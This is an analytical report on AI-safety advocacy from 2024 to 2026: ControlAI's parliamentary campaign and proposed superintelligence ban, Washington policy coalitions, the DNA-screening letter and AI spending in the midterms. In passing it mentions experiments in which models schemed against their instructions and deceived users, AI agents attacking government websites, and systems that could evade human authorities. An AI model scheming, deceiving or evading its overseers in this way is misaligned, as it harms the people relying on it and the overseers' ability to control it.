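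Lawmakers have no reason to believe a stranger who claims that AI might cause human extinction, so García Martínez opens by showing them a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and lets them read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. She then explains that developers train their models rather than program each behaviour, so they often cannot tell why a model acts as it does. Other material includes experiments in which models schemed against their instructions, comparisons with the safety rules for bridges and medicines, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run. In that poll, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.

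Some lawmakers suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. When other lawmakers assume that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, she asks them whether boards always prevent harm.

Relying on famous names suits people with little time, but it gives them a one-sided introduction. A campaign group is unlikely to spend much of its 45 minutes on researchers such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly.

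The lawmaker then decides whether to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. Signatories say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. They praise specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

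Staffers and MPs who saw a draft told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez admits to having feared at times that they were right. ControlAI kept the word because it thought the message too important to change on the advice of a few people. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, so the advice was wrong, though a softer text might have attracted more of them.

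The wording also makes the statement easier to sign than the word "extinction" might suggest. A signatory agrees that eminent people have warned of extinction, which is a matter of record, and need not personally predict it. The request for regulation was moderate too, with no mention of a ban. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the government elected in 2024 had promised to address the lack of rules for developing the most capable models. A Labour MP who signed was therefore asking the party to keep its promise.

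### How support grew

García Martínez describes three stages of growth. The first few supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wanted to take the risk alone. The number of supporters then rose steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as staff held more briefings. After that, supporters introduced colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's website, and each new signature took less work. By early 2026 she thought the message was spreading "faster and faster".

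The published totals support only part of this account. By mid-May 2025, ControlAI had briefed just over 70 lawmakers, and about one in three had signed.

| Date | Signatories | Average gain since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 23 | |
| December 2025 | Just over 100 | About 11 a month |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 5 a month |
| Late July 2026 | More than 125 | Few, if any, reported |

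The July figure comes from Fortune (2026), which credited Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and former MP, with leading the campaign in Parliament. Recruitment did speed up after the first 40 or 50 signatures, but it slowed again in 2026. The most willing lawmakers may all have signed by then. ControlAI had also begun pressing for a prohibition, so its staff had other things to ask for in meetings.

lgonza, a forum author who collaborates with ControlAI, and a co-author give the fullest figures, which run to 5 May 2026. They count 125 signatories in 16 months, more than 160 meetings and about three full-time staff working on British lawmakers. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, 48.5% signed. That is a high rate, although it covers only people who had agreed to a meeting. It says nothing about the many who never replied.

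The rate also suggests that many signatures came without a briefing. If ControlAI had held exactly 160 first meetings with people who were not yet supporters, it would have gained about 78 signatures from them:

125 − (48.5% × 160) ≈ 47

Some meetings were follow-ups, so the number who signed without a briefing could be higher. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails led to only five to ten signatures. Most of the others who signed without a briefing presumably heard about the campaign from colleagues or the press, or signed after an email from ControlAI. Their signatures are better evidence that support was spreading within Parliament than the monthly totals are.

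García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign. Sexualised deepfakes had made some lawmakers doubt that existing law was adequate, and AI was visibly improving. MPs who signed in December 2025 therefore had more reason to worry than those who heard the same briefing a year earlier.

### Was this unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded and still belong to, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed all this and asked for criticism. They also recommended giving ControlAI more money.

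Several of the eight campaigns make poor comparisons. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs who organised themselves. The closest match in speed is the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, which signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's rate looks slightly better:

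125 ÷ 16 × 12 ≈ 94 a year

But this compares parliamentarians of every kind with MPs alone. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the 93 at Westminster split almost equally between MPs and peers. That makes about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than lgonza does, which would lower the rate to about 28 a year.

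| Campaign | MPs gained | Period | MPs a year | Staff working on Parliament | MPs a year per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 | 12 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 | 17–35 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

On this count the People's Pledge was two and a half times as fast as ControlAI, which only equalled Zero Hour, a campaign lgonza ranked well below ControlAI. However, Zero Hour's average covers more than five years, and a campaign may recruit fastest at the start. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. The Big Ask asked much less of its 412 MPs, who only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion.

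The last column understates how productive ControlAI's staff were, because they spent much of their time on people who weren't MPs. Only 42% of García Martínez's first 140 introductory briefings were with MPs. If MPs took up the same share of all three advisers' time, the advisers gained about 28 MPs for each year of full-time work on MPs, close to the top estimate for the People's Pledge. ControlAI's staff were therefore about as productive as those of the other small campaigns, though the group recruited MPs more slowly than the fastest of those campaigns.

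ControlAI also started from a weaker position than the People's Pledge. A Labour donor chaired the Pledge, a former member of Labour's ruling committee directed it, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Polls already showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum. Many of the 87 MPs had probably wanted one for years, so the Pledge did not have to persuade them. When ControlAI began, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu.

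The subject was not as new to Westminster as that suggests. Britain had held an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and Labour had promised regulation. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who supports ControlAI, had sat on the Lords committee that heard Toby Ord's warning about AI in 2020 and 2021. Even so, getting 46 MPs, starting with none, to support a statement containing the word "extinction" was probably harder than recruiting 46 Eurosceptics.

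Peers may also be more useful for work on AI than their lack of votes in the Commons suggests. They don't face elections, so they stayed in place in 2024 when about half of all MPs were replaced. The Conservative Environment Network, another of lgonza's examples, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at that election. ControlAI's signatories come from several parties, which should protect it from losing so many at once.

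### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The peers were the first signatories to raise the issue in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes official records. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" and asked whether ministers would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

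Debates of this kind do not change the law, but they make a minister state a position that others can quote. ControlAI deserves a good part of the credit for Lord Hunt's debate, but other groups were also trying to persuade the same lawmakers. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked members of PauseAI, a separate campaign, for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). García Martínez cites MPs' speeches that month as one sign that her own group's message was spreading.

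In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened human life, national security or critical infrastructure on a large scale, and would require the minister to write a report on what could cause such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it. The House had not considered it by early May, and it is unclear whether it has since.

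Sobel went much further on 8 September with a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in Britain, restrict work that might lead to them, and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

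The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously harm Britain's security by displacing or evading the human authorities responsible for it. A court would therefore not have to measure intelligence. But somebody would have to judge what a system could do before it was built, and even the AI Security Institute finds such predictions difficult for models it can test. For this reason, the restrictions on earlier work would matter most in practice and would probably cause the most argument.

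Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The lawmakers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In May, 93 MPs and peers had signed ControlAI's milder statement. If most of the 70 came from that group, about three-quarters of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament were willing to back a ban.

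A backbencher can introduce a bill after a short speech, but the government controls most of the time needed to pass it. Ministers said the ban was not the "right approach" and that they were exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's next debate was due on 13 November. It may not have taken place, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), published five days later, described another debate as the first of its kind. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and ControlAI supporter, had already planned to call for restrictions on superintelligence in the Commons on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

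Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, rejected new legislation at Labour's autumn conference, saying that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. The country lacked the power stations and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can license their training material, and those that don't are more likely to be sued than prosecuted.

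Narayan's point about data centres is stronger. The leading American companies can train their models in the United States, so a British ban alone would stop very little. Sobel intends his bill as a first step towards international rules, so its success would depend on foreign governments, which British MPs have no power to remove.

### Who gets to see a minister

Signatures from backbenchers give a campaign little power over ministers. Labour won a majority of more than 170 in 2024, and with a majority that size, nearly 90 of its MPs would have to vote with the opposition to defeat the government. About 46 MPs from all parties had signed ControlAI's statement, and signing did not commit them to rebel. The 81 Conservatives who defied their leaders over Europe in October 2011 lost the vote but showed David Cameron that the issue could split his party, whereas superintelligence does not yet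 threaten to split Labour.

AI companies spend more of their effort on ministers. lgonza and a co-author searched official records from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters. DSIT, which then led AI policy, held 314 of these, or about five a week. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across government and none at DSIT.

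They calculated that industry had 8.7 meetings at DSIT for every one held by other groups. That ratio fits their total of 350 meetings, of which 314 were with industry and 36 with other groups. But they also give the non-industry total as 28, which would make the ratio 11.2. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the imbalance is large on either figure.

The count does not measure influence. A minister might meet Google about a new office or a hospital project without discussing safety. The records leave out phone calls, informal conversations and meetings with political advisers, which could help either the companies or their critics. They also exclude advice from inside government. The AI Security Institute was part of DSIT throughout this period, and its chief technology officer was advising the prime minister.

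Burnham's later conduct suggests that this inside advice matters a great deal. On 30 November 2026 he told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people could detect when AI was going wrong and intervene, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes the warning to his recent talks with the institute and the heads of AI companies, and does not mention ControlAI or the letter from lawmakers.

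The campaign may still have helped. The lawmakers had asked Burnham in September to use the G20 presidency, and within weeks he promised to put AI "centre stage" there. ControlAI had also briefed Downing Street, though under his predecessor. But in the same weeks an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, and AI agents attacked government websites abroad. In late November somebody attacked Britain's own welfare department, apparently using AI. Any prime minister would have paid attention to that attack. Burnham's proposed compact also omits the ban the lawmakers wanted.

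### Plain warnings or expert advice?

García Martínez thinks people who study AI policy should spend more time explaining it to politicians. Few lawmakers have time to look for technical papers, and many were astonished to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users. She wants lawmakers to take a position in public so that their colleagues see it is safe to do the same. She is willing to compromise on the details of a policy, but she tells other campaigners not to change their message to suit the listener, because she thinks a lawmaker who hears a softened version has not agreed to anything useful.

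She cites a forum writer called Mass_Driver, who estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. Mass_Driver thinks the main problem is that AI companies profit from taking risks, so another paper will change little unless somebody persuades the government to change those incentives. García Martínez puts less weight on the ratio but agrees that advocates need more money.

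People who favour expert advice start from what a government could write into law and enforce now. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has argued that the science of AI risk and the standards for managing it are still at an early stage, so it wanted Britain to legislate in steps, perhaps leaving a new safety regulator for a later bill and giving ministers temporary powers in the meantime. In August 2026, oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* recommended compulsory testing before companies release their most powerful models. Most of those companies had already voluntarily accepted similar principles in Seoul in 2024. A minister could make those promises binding without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible or how to define it.

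Supporters of this approach can point to Burnham's speech and to the AI Security Institute, which grew without a mass campaign. But three years of good access have not produced a law requiring companies to submit their models for testing. In July 2026 the government was still promising a bill to make regulation support growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the November announcement relied on companies to cooperate. Public campaigning has not produced such a law either, though ControlAI has been trying for only two years.

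The disagreement is largely about why ministers hesitate. If they do not understand the danger or cannot find a workable rule, a trusted expert can help them more than a backbencher with a petition. If they understand the danger but fear losing investment or angering Washington, more advice will not remove that fear, but public pressure might at least make it harder for them to do nothing. Burnham's speech suggests that understanding is no longer the main obstacle in Downing Street. That strengthens the case for campaigning, though it does not show that a ban is the right goal.

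Each approach has drawbacks that its supporters tend to play down. A campaign that warns of extinction may lose credibility if several years pass without a disaster, even if the warning was reasonable. It can also draw attention away from other problems. Breese describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already causes, such as its effects on mental health. When ministers are advised in private, the public can't see who persuaded them or what they decided to ignore.

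The campaigners depend on the experts. A peer who questioned the government in January 2026 relied on warnings from the AI Security Institute and the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, according to Westminster Brief. On the day of Burnham's speech, the institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). ControlAI's staff had been telling lawmakers much the same since 2024, but an MP can now attribute it to the government's own scientists.

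The bill also raises the question of who writes what lawmakers propose. The cross-party group's secretariat drafted speeches for its members, while ControlAI drafted an entire criminal law and advertised on its website for an MP to introduce it. Sobel, however, already favoured an international prohibition, as he wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Companies and charities often suggest legal wording to MPs, and ControlAI at least published its draft under its own name, so opponents can see where it came from.

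### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and the co-author, or about 11 a month, compared with roughly three a month for each British adviser. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that this led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Hearings allow members to question witnesses at length, so they may do more to inform a legislature than a list of signatures. It is less clear how many of the 100 lawmakers changed their minds. The figures also come from the campaign and its collaborators.

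Progress with lawmakers themselves has been slower in Washington. The equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress in about nine months, along with aides in more than 90 offices. Aides can help shape a bill, but they cannot publicly commit their employers to anything. Technology companies also have far more lobbyists there, and investors who oppose regulation spend heavily on elections.

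In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, a pause in developing advanced AI and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and companies that broke the law would face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty". ControlAI says it is working with legislators outside Britain on similar bans, but that does not show how much it contributed to this one. Pinsent Masons thought the bill unlikely to succeed because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. An American ban would matter much more than a British one because it would cover most of the companies that ControlAI's staff describe in their briefings.

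## Coalitions across parties, companies and campaign groups in Washington

ControlAI asks each lawmaker to endorse its own warning. Other groups that want stronger AI rules have sought allies in Washington, including conservative think tanks and the heads of AI companies, who disagree with them on many subjects. These alliances became more useful after 2023, as opponents of regulation organised and began to say that a few rich donors had paid for the worry about AI.

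### Why safety groups wanted more allies

Ted Lieu, the congressman who had signed a statement on extinction risk, said in 2023 that advanced AI had left him "freaked out". A year later he was co-chair of a House task force on AI and was harder to persuade. He told Politico that fear alone could not justify a law and that he "would need to know what is the threat". By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying Congress, arguing that strict safety rules would let China overtake America. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, had talked with IBM and its allies for months, and he called licences for the most capable models "the wrong path".

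The industry then turned to elections. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed and the Senate removed after members of both parties objected. Leading the Future's two directors said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that they would be the "counterforce".

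In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn the public against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI catastrophe and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. As evidence that the spending had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

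Open Philanthropy replied that it believed technology had greatly improved people's lives and that AI could too. It said leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI also posed unprecedented risks. It described the work it funded as thoughtful and nonpartisan.

The poll is poor evidence for Sacks's charge, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their exposure to Open Philanthropy's grantees. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion includes money for studying AI risk as well as publicising it, so some of it paid for laboratory work. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors' money had caused the public's fear of AI, people would presumably worry about extinction instead.

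Weiss-Blatt's finding about the donors is harder to dismiss, because many groups that appear independent do share a few funders, which makes their agreement less persuasive. The safety groups could weaken that objection by finding people with different funders, politics and commercial interests who would ask for the same thing.

### Almost 40 people and some private dinners

Three organisations started the AI Policy Leadership Network in mid-2026: Horizon, which places fellows in government; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national-security think tank; and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank. FAI told its supporters that the first group had almost 40 members from federal agencies, Congress, think tanks and industry. The group travelled to San Francisco to meet leaders in AI development, and was due to meet senior policy figures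 at private dinners in Washington over the following months.

The network costs much less per person than Horizon's fellowship, because its members already have jobs. Elections may also disrupt it less. When Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, a Republican aide who loses an influential committee post may already know, through it, the Democrat who takes over the subject.

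There is no public sign yet that the network has changed a policy. FAI's announcement came about a month after the network started, when there could hardly have been a change to report. The same newsletter lists more than a dozen government decisions that FAI connects to its scholars' work, and mentions the network only under fellowships. It does not name the members or the people they met, so readers cannot tell whether the members heard from critics of the AI companies as well as from the companies. This matters because an official who learns about AI from its developers may adopt their view of which rules are practical.

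Horizon and FAI also jointly run a three-day workshop for people considering a career in AI policy. The 2025 workshop had 42 participants, and some now work for or with the White House science office, the federal AI testing centre and the House committee on China, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*. Nearly 90% said the workshop had made them more excited about a policy career. The jobs are better evidence of the workshop's effect, because people tend to be enthusiastic just after a free trip to Washington, but some participants would have found those jobs anyway.

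### Teaching each party separately, or both together

The best-established programme at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, which is for conservatives only. It takes 20 people for eight weeks of lunches, dinners and reading, with a weekend retreat and a two-page policy memo. Fellows keep their jobs and can receive $1,500 if their employer's ethics office allows it. Of the 38 fellows and alumni that FAI lists, 15 work in Congress, including three on the staff of Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz had objected to nonprofits paying the salaries of federal AI staff, which FAI does not do.

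FAI renamed the programme the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for its next round, evidently to match Trump's preferred name for AI. The topics are national security, energy, competition with China, jobs, and "Safety & Family", which covers AI's effect on children. No session is specifically about losing control of an AI system or about engineered diseases, though the national security session might include them.

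The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) invites people from both parties to a longer and stricter course. Participants in its *U.S. AI Policy Program* spend five hours a week for 12 weeks studying how companies develop AI, how it might affect the economy and national security, and which rules American and foreign governments have proposed. They may list the course on a CV only if they attend at least nine of the 12 sessions, write a memo or opinion article and pass an oral exam. GovAI, whose American branch Cruz had called a shell, now teaches federal staff in an office near Dupont Circle. It tries to keep the dinner to $20 per person, and lets officials decline it or pay for themselves.

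Former Obama and Biden officials started the American Innovation Policy Forum in 2026 to work out a centre-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Its founder, Alex Roark, told Axios (*Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*) that the group would hold listening sessions around the country and that its fellows would then brief lawmakers on what to do. As an example of local anger, Roark cited Utah, where the governor asked people to save water during a heat wave in the same month that developers proposed an enormous data centre. Because they make recommendations to lawmakers, the forum's fellows are closer to advocates than FAI's or GovAI's participants are.

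| Programme | Participants | Format | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Leadership Network | Almost 40 people from government, think tanks and industry | San Francisco trip, private dinners | Mixed |
| FAI's fellowship | 20 policy professionals a round | 8 weeks, 2–4 hours a week, retreat, memo | Conservative |
| GovAI's seminar | Federal staff and think-tank researchers | 12 weeks, 5 hours a week, memo and exam | Bipartisan |
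| American Innovation Policy Forum | Fellows, advised by former officials | Listening sessions, then briefings for lawmakers | Centre-left |

Republican and Democratic aides may learn more readily from people who share their politics. But the Republican programme starts with China and the family, the Democratic one starts with data centres, and neither starts with catastrophe. Someone who wants Congress to prepare for long-term AI risk would have to find a danger that both parties already recognise, and biological weapons are a good candidate.

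### The letter on synthetic DNA

In a letter on 4 June 2026, more than 100 people called on Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. FAI organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, another think tank, according to Quartz (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta.

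Researchers can order DNA online and have it delivered, and scientists have known for more than 20 years how to rebuild a virus from such pieces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) sets out what the signatories want DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to do:

- Compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences before shipping it.
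- Check that the customer is a legitimate user.
- Keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check.

The third step deals with a weakness in the first. Someone could split a dangerous sequence into pieces that look harmless and buy each from a different supplier. No single supplier would see a reason to refuse, but investigators could later match the records. The signatories added that people are less likely to try this if they know somebody can trace them.

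The letter's wording helped people with opposing views of AI to sign it. The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence on present danger is "genuinely mixed". They stressed that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society slowly, could therefore sign alongside company heads who expect very fast change. Ben Brooks, another signatory, wrote that the letter had brought together "some unusual bedfellows", in a comment republished in the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

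The signatories also had practical reasons to join. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, many large DNA suppliers already screen their orders voluntarily and want the same rules for everyone. A law would make less careful competitors pay for screening too. Christine Wormuth, a former Army secretary who runs the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, has worked on the issue because of the danger itself. She called screening "a practical, effective solution" at a time when new tools were outpacing safeguards.

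Screening addresses a danger that, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted, the AI companies' own technology had helped to create, but the letter's proposals would place duties on other firms and none on AI developers. That makes the chief executives' signatures less impressive than they first appear, though it does not make screening a bad idea. FAI was also linked to the companies through Dean Ball, who led the letter with two FAI colleagues, took a senior job at OpenAI soon afterwards and remained a non-resident fellow of the think tank.

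The organisers wanted Congress to pass a law "this session", and said that members were already working on one. A letter to the White House science office, published soon afterwards by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), cited the organisers' letter and warned that some suppliers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records. It added that Biden's revoked order on AI had told the government to deal with this misuse. But there is no sign that Congress had made screening compulsory by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

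### What the allies still disagree about

The coalition held together because it made only one request, the cost was small, and most of the companies that would pay were willing to. Few disputes in AI policy meet these conditions.

Company interests divide the same people almost immediately. In June 2026, the month Altman and Amodei both signed the DNA letter, political networks funded by OpenAI's president and by Anthropic's staff spent more than $20 million on opposite sides of a race for one seat in Congress.

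Chip exports are another source of conflict. CNAS runs a separate group, described in its *AI Leadership Forum*, that includes representatives of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic, GovAI's director, and a member of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, chairs it. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about export controls, but both can support the forum's aim of American leadership in AI, partly because the meaning of leadership is still, as CNAS admits, "vague and contested". FAI has taken a clearer side, with two of its scholars calling a bill called the MATCH Act the "missing piece" of America's export-control strategy.

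They also disagree about preemption, meaning whether federal law should override state AI laws. Leading the Future wants one national rulebook with light duties, and FAI is close to this position. Ball argued that the Justice Department should challenge Colorado's law on AI discrimination, and the department later joined a case against it. FAI also prefers voluntary testing of new models to a compulsory licence, whereas many safety groups want binding rules. Party loyalty does not decide these positions, however, since two other FAI scholars called the proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act a "disaster".

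Safety groups might accept some override of state laws in return for federal duties strong enough to replace them. Obernolte, who rejected licences in 2024, worked with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a draft federal AI bill that would also give the government's testing centre $100 million. Whether safety groups would accept this draft depends on how much state law it would override.

Even the safety groups disagree. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describe a dispute over whether to persuade every developer to stop making models more capable or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. People who want Anthropic to win the race will welcome its money, while those who want the race to end have good reason to be wary of it.

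### AlgorithmWatch's case against a single focus

Groups that work on AI's present harms have a deeper objection to these alliances. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, explains it in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects superintelligence as the sole focus of policy. It wants governments to assess how AI affects people's rights, involve the communities that AI harms, and hold companies responsible for systems already in use.

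They first object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. If a government assumes that somebody will build it, the only remaining task is to make it safe, and nobody asks whether citizens want it. This is a fair criticism of many AI executives, but not of ControlAI, whose campaign assumes that governments can forbid superintelligence.

Their second complaint is about false precision. Surveys that ask researchers how likely a catastrophe is collect personal judgements, and putting these into a formula does not turn them into measurements. Loi and colleagues also argue that the formula determines the answer in advance, because if future generations are almost unlimited in number, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only people alive now. They add that analysts neglect dangers with longer chains of causes. For example, human rights abuses might weaken a democracy,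 which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival.

The case for preparing does not need future generations, however. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone now alive:

expected deaths = 1% × 8 billion = 80 million

That would justify a very large effort even if nobody cared about people not yet born. AlgorithmWatch's stronger point is that the 1% is a guess, and this calculation does not make it more reliable.

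Thirdly, Loi and colleagues think that a focus on extinction looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, and that it spares governments harder arguments about power and fairness. They add that it suits AI companies, which can fund safety research and seem responsible without changing their business. The DNA letter partly supports this, since the companies backed a rule that would bind other firms. But it also weakens the claim that present and distant concerns are "structurally at odds", because Kapoor, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media companies, all signed it and could support the rule without ranking extinction above discrimination.

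AlgorithmWatch cites the fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office as evidence of influence. The placement proves access, but not that Heinrich neglected present harms. The 2026 elections gave a better idea of which problems voters and candidates cared about.

### What $72 million bought in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to Transformer's tracker, cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The industry's side spent $27.9 million, while groups that wanted stronger rules or wanted to punish politicians close to the industry spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that put the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

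Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, which has one arm for each party and significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. According to Gage and to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a related nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections. By 2026, AI companies and their executives were funding much of both sides of the debate, which Sacks had accused effective altruist donors of buying.

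The largest fight was the June primary for New York's 12th district, which accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores came second, even though, by Stan's figures, about $15 million was spent supporting him and more than $8.1 million opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without gaining an obvious opponent of safety laws. But other state legislators will have noticed that writing such a law can attract $8 million in opposition spending.

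Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing the winner in a safe seat costs little and improves a committee's record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of such a network's power comes from politicians' fear of it, so a record inflated by safe wins is useful as long as politicians believe it.

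| Network | Aim | Results in November, from Gage's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | All four Democrats won; one of five Republicans won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Make AI industry money a liability | All ten politicians they opposed lost |

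Gage counts 11 wins out of 11 for the last two groups, but both opposed Jon Husted, an Ohio senator, so they had ten separate targets. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, and his is the only defeat of the ten that the national swing to the Democrats cannot explain.

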